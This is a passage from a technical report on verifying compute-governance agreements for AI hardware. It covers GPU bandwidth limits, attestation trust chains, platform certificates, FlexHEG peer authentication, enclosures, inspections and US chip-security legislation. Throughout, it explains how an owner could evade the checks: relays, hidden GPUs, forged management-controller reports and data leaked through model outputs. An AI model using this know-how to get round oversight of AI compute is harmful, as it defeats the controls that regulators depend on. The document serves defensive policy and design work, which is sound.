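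A test that also requires a lot of data would be harder to relay. If the verifier asks two chips to exchange 100 GB within a second, a relay needs a link of at least 800 Gb/s, so a slow hidden link would not be enough. The data should be unpredictable so that the relay cannot generate it locally. Authentication should also cover all the traffic. If chips only challenge one another occasionally, a relay can forward the challenges to an authorised chip and send the training data to a different chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect occasional challenges to provide less security than encrypting everything.

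### Enforcement in the GPU, the switch or the adapter

If the owner cooperates, management software may be the easiest place to impose a limit. The experiments in *SPICE* (2026), for example, used a standard Linux tool to restrict each copy of a model to between 1 and 10 Gb/s. But anyone who administers the machine can remove such a limit, so a governed system needs a hardware limit.

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness | Time needed |
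|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | All the GPU's traffic passes through it | It may not know how the rest of the cluster is connected | 3.7 to 7.9 years for new designs to displace old chips |
| Switch | One device can restrict many GPUs | The owner can connect cables around it | Under two years for external equipment |
| Network adapter | Another company could add it to existing servers | NVLink traffic does not pass through it | Possibly sooner than a new GPU |

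In principle, the GPU is the best place to enforce these limits. It could encrypt everything it sends over NVLink or PCIe and accept keys only for approved peers. NVIDIA already advertises NVLink encryption on Blackwell, but encryption that protects customers' data does not limit which peers receive the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that building the limits into the GPU would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Integrated hardware would not restrict GPUs that owners already have. A fault could also disable expensive chips, and if the regulator can change a limit remotely, attackers could try to forge the command.

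Network switches are better for existing machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that special network equipment could be ready in under two years. Because the equipment is visible, inspectors might be able to confirm with a camera that a physical switch is set to low bandwidth. But O'Gara and colleagues note that a network switch receives information only about devices directly connected to it, and that data centres use different layouts and suppliers. A rule for all network switches could also affect companies that do no AI training.

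Petrie and Aarne favour the network adapter as a place to add checks without redesigning the GPU. Their modified adapter would have direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so it would not have to rely on the accelerator's reports. They would put it in an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering, because an owner may find it easier to disconnect an added part than a circuit built into the GPU. The enclosure would also have to block other PCIe routes. On servers with NVLink, the adapter would need a trusted GPU or switch to help it measure the fastest traffic.

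Another suggestion is to replace the HMC. The HMC can manage the GPUs, but the main flow of training data does not pass through it, so it seems a poor place to measure bandwidth.

Slow external switches combined with inspections therefore look like the most credible option for machines already in use. Limits built into future GPUs could reduce the need for inspections, but only if the GPUs also refuse unencrypted connections.

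### The cost to lawful users

A pod has to be large enough to run the models its owner is allowed to use. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB for its parameters at 16 bits each, while eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. A limit of eight GPUs would therefore interfere with lawful inference (running a trained model for users), although a compressed version might fit. Larger pods also serve more users per GPU, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart chose 128.

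Their 1 Mb/s limit is reasonable for text but much too slow for many image and video services. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to leave the pod, even if 128 GPUs could generate hundreds in that time. They suggest overseeing pods that handle images and video more closely, or compressing the data before it crosses the slow link. If those pods had a higher limit, the owner could hide gradients among the images.

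Scientific computing is harder to accommodate. A climate simulation may divide the atmosphere among thousands of processors, which exchange results at the boundaries after every step. A fixed set could make this impractical, even though the simulation doesn't train an AI model. Exempting such users would require a way to confirm what they run, and one attraction of limiting bandwidth was that it avoided this requirement.

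The limit may also restrict the wrong part of AI development. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could come to use most of their computing to generate training text. Separate pods could do this at full speed because they would send out only text. The limit would then mostly restrict how often the pods could load an updated model.

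## Design studies: which parts a governance scheme must trust

Any rule for a governed system, whether it limits the size of a pod or the total work its chips may do, needs evidence that the owner is complying. The server parts that can spoil this evidence vary with the claim being checked. For example, a verifier will notice if a retimer makes a GPU's signature invalid, but the retimer can help hide that the GPU is in another rack.

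### Five claims and the parts they depend on

In end-to-end signing, the part being verified signs its evidence together with a random number from the verifier, and the verifier checks the signature on its own equipment. The parts in between can then delay or drop the message but cannot change it undetected.

For simple claims, a signed report removes most of the server from the list of parts a verifier must trust. A verifier that uses an inventory to check that a GPU is genuine has to trust the board's identity chip, the HMC, the BMC and any proxy in front of the BMC. With a signed report, it has to trust only the GPU's root of trust and NVIDIA's control of its signing keys. A claim about firmware also depends on NVIDIA's reference values.

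The statement "exactly eight GPUs are here" combines three claims: the owner has at least eight, the machine has no more than eight, and all eight are in this machine. Signatures from eight GPUs show only that the owner has access to at least eight. The scheme must still trust the CPLDs however many GPUs sign, because a CPLD can keep a GPU from responding by holding it in reset.

A claim about total work is the most demanding, since an undeclared GPU can do uncounted work.

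| Claim | Parts to trust if the verifier relies on unsigned records | Parts to trust with end-to-end signing | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This GPU is genuine | Identity chip, HMC, BMC, any proxy | GPU's root of trust, maker's signing keys | Where the GPU is |
| It runs approved firmware | The same parts, and the GPU's own firmware | The same as for a genuine GPU, plus the maker's reference values | Changes since the last measurement |
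| Exactly N GPUs are here | The same parts, plus any FPGA or CPLD that controls reset and presence signals | GPUs' roots of trust, for "at least N" only | Extra GPUs, relayed reports |
| They are joined in this way | BMC, switches, NVLink control software, host, network adapters | GPUs and switches, if they sign lists of their neighbours | Connections that bypass those parts |
| They did no more than this much work | GPU counters, driver, host software, power sensors | Counters, clock and root of trust in every GPU that contributed | Work by undeclared GPUs |

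The third column assumes that the verifier checks each report itself. If the verifier instead relies on software in a protected virtual machine, the scheme must also trust the CPU and its memory. TEE.fail showed that an owner can forge that CPU's report.

### The completeness problem

Let P be the set of GPUs that the owner has and R the set that return valid, fresh reports. The signatures establish that every member of R is also in P, so

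number in P ≥ number in R

The statements that members of R sign about themselves do not put an upper limit on P. For example, eight GPUs can all produce valid signatures while a ninth is switched off, disconnected from the management bus or in another building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for all use of known data centres, and confirming that there are no hidden ones. Better evidence from server parts can help with the first task but does very little to find hidden data centres.

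The maker's sales records can supply part of the missing upper limit, though tracing every chip is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. The individual data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

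According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. At 120 kW each, about 80 GB200 racks, with almost 6,000 GPUs, would fit under that limit, not counting power for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the computing power needed for a violation keeps falling, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of declared chips does.

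Innocent hardware faults make the count even harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, used Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 a day, though many may need only a restart. A verifier therefore cannot treat every missing report as a violation and would have to see the broken GPUs.

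### Making every part sign

The most obvious response to an unattested part is to give it a key. In the DGX H100 inventory, 17 of 37 parts have an external root of trust. If the other 20, including the retimers, CPLDs and power supplies, could sign too, an owner who reprogrammed a CPLD to hide four GPUs would risk exposure, because the CPLD's digest would change. Keys would help in the same way against every attack that depends on altered firmware.

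It doesn't establish which parts make up the server. Thirty-seven valid reports show that at least 37 genuine parts answered, but there may be others that didn't, so the completeness problem remains even with more reports. Each part also reports only on itself, as the Open Compute Project's model intends.

Evidence of which parts a system contains would require those parts to sign statements about their neighbours. In a full GB200 rack, the 72 GPUs occupy every switch port. If every switch chip signed a list of the GPU keys it had authenticated at its ports, and the lists contained only the 72 declared GPUs, no port would be left for a 73rd. An extra GPU could still connect through a network adapter, so the lists would limit only the number of GPUs connected through NVLink. NVIDIA's published measurement list for its newest switch chip has no entry for authenticated GPU keys.

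The reference values for this approach are partly in place. *TCG Component RIM*, from the US National Security Agency's tool documentation, describes a standard file of known good values for individual parts such as graphics adapters, with extensions for SPDM.

Installed servers are the main obstacle, because a firmware update can't normally give a chip a protected key that its maker left out. The owner would have to replace boards. With more signers, the verifier must also trust keys from more makers and handle more false alarms. If each part wrongly failed 1% of checks, about 8% of servers would fail a check of eight GPUs, but 31% would fail a check of all 37 parts.

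### Platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of what a particular server contains. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM standard, defines the certificate in its *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026). The certificate asserts that the server has one or more unique roots of trust, such as a TPM, and a specific set of components. Each component's entry can include its manufacturer, model, serial number and network address.

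The server's maker would issue the certificate at the factory. When the server arrives, the verifier checks the signature, confirms that the named root of trust responds to a fresh request, and compares the list with the parts it finds. The Trusted Computing Group explains that if an integrator or reseller later changes the server, it can issue a delta certificate that records the change.

This would give the verifier signed evidence to justify asking about GPUs the owner had hidden, and about retimers and CPLDs missing from an edited inventory, provided the maker had listed them.

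The certificate is signed, but the comparison is weak because the current serial numbers of parts without keys still come from the BMC, and a dishonest owner can make the BMC report the certified list. The certificate also describes the server as it was at signing, so it remains valid after the owner adds a ninth GPU. If the owner moves the parts but keeps the root of trust reachable, the right TPM will still respond.

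A governance scheme that uses delta certificates must decide whose signatures to accept. An owner that acts as its own integrator could certify its own changes. The maker's staff may not be neutral either, as the alleged conduct of two Supermicro employees in the dummy-server case suggests.

The format can carry more than serial numbers. NSA's *v2.1 Overview* describes the latest version as a list of components, each with a flexible set of traits, so a maker could perhaps include the public key of every part that has one. The verifier could then challenge those parts directly and rely on the BMC only for parts without keys.

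### Chips that authenticate their peers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models from theft, tries to avoid having to trust the rest of the server by treating the accelerator as a separate security domain. Only the accelerator decrypts incoming data, and it encrypts the data again before the host can export it. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the host or intercepts the links.

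For governance, the accelerators would also have to control who receives the data. Petrie and Aarne describe how to do this with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposed family of designs that add a small, auditable "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips. Their procedure for forming a cluster is as follows.

1. The owner declares which devices may send data to which others, using each device's unique identifier.
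2. Each guarantee processor picks out the devices that its own chip needs to send to.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission and receives an approval certificate with the public keys of those devices. In a decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key for the data it will send.
5. It encrypts that session key separately for each approved device and sends it to them.
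6. The receiving processors decrypt the session key and may check the approval themselves.
7. They load the key into their decryption circuits, and the data can flow.

The scheme does not have to trust retimers, cables or ordinary switches, because none of them has a key. An unapproved GPU connected to the same switch cannot read any of the data. The scheme does have to trust switches that add up numbers in transit, because they must decrypt the data, and these switches would need their own guarantee processors.

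Petrie and Aarne use one session key per sender, because AI chips often send the same data to many other chips. An owner that breaks into one receiver can read messages from every sender whose key that receiver holds, and can imitate those senders. The imitation would be limited if senders occasionally signed with their private keys.

### Counting the work behind an output

Peer authentication also allows a partial answer to the completeness problem. The scheme is meant to prove that no ninth GPU contributed to a given result, rather than that no ninth GPU exists.

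Petrie and Aarne would place an "interlock" on the only path for data into and out of each accelerator. The interlock keeps a log of how many operations each chip has contributed. For example, GPU A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. A single running total could count A's work twice and reach 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips would take about 30 MB.

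Some data, such as answers to users, has to leave in readable form, and an owner could use that route to pass work to undeclared GPUs. When the results came back, the interlock would record them as outside data, and the scheme could require an audit of that data or delay it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay before the next run could use the result, reaching 10²⁷ operations in sequence would take more than two years.

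All of this depends on the interlock being the only path and on the chip's count being right. Ansari compares three ways to meter work on the chip. Adapting the debugging counters that GPUs already have is the cheapest and weakest option. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only that one part. The third design spreads thousands of security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but no single boundary would protect them all.

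Petrie and Aarne estimate that, without dedicated circuits, an H100 would use about 3% of its computing power to encrypt all its NVLink traffic and about 0.5% to encrypt all its PCIe traffic. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 has encryption circuits for PCIe but would probably need additional ones for NVLink. Hopper servers are therefore poor candidates for this approach. Blackwell servers, which NVIDIA advertises as having NVLink encryption, are better candidates.

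### Response times and relays

An authenticated chip could still be in the wrong place. O'Gara and colleagues describe a check in which servers at known locations send the chip a random challenge over the internet and time its signed reply. The servers' distances from the chip are estimated from these times and combined to locate it.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 km away. A relay can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slower reply enlarges the area where the chip could be, and a regulator could respond by assuming that the chip is in the worst location within that area.

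Many methods assume typical internet delays instead of the speed of light, because that narrows the area where the chip could be. An owner who rents a private fibre or satellite link can then make a chip seem closer than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using many servers and repeated measurements. They also warn that the method fails completely if the owner can copy the chip's private key into another chip at the approved location.

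The check is much more useful for export controls than for checking a server's composition. It might show that a GPU is in Malaysia rather than China, but each millisecond of unexplained delay is equivalent to 150 km of distance, so it can't show which server the GPU is in. The chip also needs a path to the internet, which operators of high-security data centres may not want to provide.

### Sealed enclosures

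Enclosures let the verifier inspect a set of parts once and then detect any later change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines an enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with it, the chips erase their secrets, including the private key for signing claims. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

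If the enclosure holds a whole server, one signature can in effect cover parts that have no keys, such as retimers and CPLDs, because the seal shows they are the same parts the inspector saw. But a seal does not stop an administrator from sending them new firmware through a management port, so the guarantee processor, or something like it, would have to block unauthorised updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor accept changes to its own rules only when enough of several named parties have signed them.

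Larger enclosures are easier to design but harder to keep closed, because with more GPUs inside, failures are more frequent. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, an eight-GPU server would have an unexpected hardware failure about every 260 days and a 72-GPU rack about every 29 days. Spare GPUs inside the enclosure would reduce the need to open it. Cooling is also difficult because a single B200 can give off 1,200 W of heat, and air or liquid has to cross the boundary to remove it.

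The security of enclosures is hard to judge. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, all made to protect cryptographic keys. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A talk abstract from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) makes a similar point about attackers with unlimited time, which an owner effectively has.

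Simpler seals that only reveal tampering might be enough if inspectors return regularly. An owner might open one enclosure without leaving a trace, but doing so to thousands would be much riskier.

### Inspectors and monitored links

Inspectors can count GPUs without trusting any part of the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that counting chips by their unique identifiers could begin in under a year, and that jointly monitored entrances, which would record chips going in and out, would take under two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds outside monitoring of power, heat and network traffic, and compares this to the round-the-clock surveillance that nuclear inspectors increasingly use.

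Baker and colleagues also propose checking whether the declared jobs add up to the amount of computing that power measurements imply. If eight GPUs draw as much power as nine should, the verifier has a reason to inspect the hardware.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the links between the data centre and the outside world. A device at the boundary records a hash of everything that passes, and the owner keeps the original data. The verifier can later choose records at random and have a separate secure facility repeat the computation. The owner and the verifier don't need a processor that both trust. Each supplies some of the equipment and uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, to watch what the other's equipment sends.

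With this approach, the verifier needs to trust almost none of the server's chips to check the claim that no results of secret work have left the building. It relies instead on the boundary device, the repeat computation and the assumption that no other connection exists. It does not learn how many GPUs are inside, and Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computing elsewhere out of scope.

An owner can still leak data by hiding it in small variations in a model's answers. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs answering users at full speed could leak about 40 Mbit/s, or 5 MB/s. That is less than half the 13.1 MB/s that one pod needed in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication case, but an owner could lower that requirement by exchanging updates less often. GPUs doing secret training could not also answer users at full speed, so the actual leak rate should be lower. Cankaya and colleagues think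 that making the models' outputs exactly repeatable could nearly close this channel. Nobody has yet tested the complete design.

### Costs and installed servers

These approaches differ most in what they ask of servers that owners already have.

| Approach | Evidence of composition | Installed servers | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part signs | A minimum, unless parts sign lists of neighbours | Replace parts that have no key | No overall estimate found |
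| Metering and peer checks built into the AI chip | Which chips can exchange readable data | Mostly need new chips | For metering, 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| FlexHEG with a modified network adapter | The same, for traffic through the adapter | Replace the adapter and add an enclosure | $10 million to $100 million for development; 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
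| Enclosures that reveal tampering | Contents when sealed | Can be added | 2 to 10 person-years of design; usable in 1 to 3 years |
| Inspectors count chips | A direct count on the day | No change needed | Under a year |
| Monitored outside links | None inside the building | Can be added | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration |

The figures for FlexHEG and enclosures come from Petrie and Aarne, and Ansari cites the estimate for metering. These figures cover development costs, not the price of equipping each server. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate paying 1% to 2% more per server in normal circumstances ($3,000 to $6,000 on a $300,000 server) and 5% more if regulations required it ($15,000).

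Baker and colleagues also see devices outside the chip as the best way to adapt existing hardware. They warn that the strongest network taps would still need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

### Chip-security legislation

The US Chip Security Act would require some of this evidence, but only for location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent to, or transferred within, a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable.

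The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the approved site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the GPU. Here, "attestation" apparently means a company's statement, not a cryptographic report.

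The bill could therefore become law without requiring any additional server parts to sign anything. Even the strictest option would establish only where a GPU is, not what it is connected to. The passages Rehman quotes do not mention management controllers, retimers or programmable logic. The duty also seems to begin with an export or transfer, so it would not cover servers that stay in the United States or are already installed abroad, unless they change hands.

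Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. In the dummy-server case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared a warehouse before inspectors arrived.

Industry has disputed whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not comment. In mid-November, the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

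### Is partial coverage worth having?

Supporters of partial coverage argue that a verifier doesn't need perfect evidence. Ansari argues that tampering should be detectable, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, from chip features to whistleblower programmes, so that an owner who defeats one could still be caught by another. Some of the layers that rely on people could start soon.

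Sceptics can cite the same studies. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial further research. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals for international agreements they reviewed focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding undeclared ones. More signatures from declared servers could worsen that imbalance, and a long list of valid reports may make officials overconfident.

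The disagreement is partly about the adversary. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would spend little on cheating, owners who would spend heavily but fear discovery, and owners who don't care whether anyone finds out. Partial coverage can deter an owner who fears discovery. Evidence alone does nothing to stop an owner who is ready to break the agreement openly, and only a mechanism that disables the chips would help.

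The number of machines an owner has to alter matters at least as much. As in the example of the dummy servers, inspectors who examine 30 servers at random will probably expose cheating that affects 10% of them. But if two altered servers among 1,000 are enough to connect two clusters, the same inspection has only about a 6% chance of finding at least one of them. Partial coverage is therefore worth having for claims about missing GPUs or large amounts of hidden work, which involve many machines. It is much weaker for claims about how clusters are connected, where a verifier would have to check every possible bridge.
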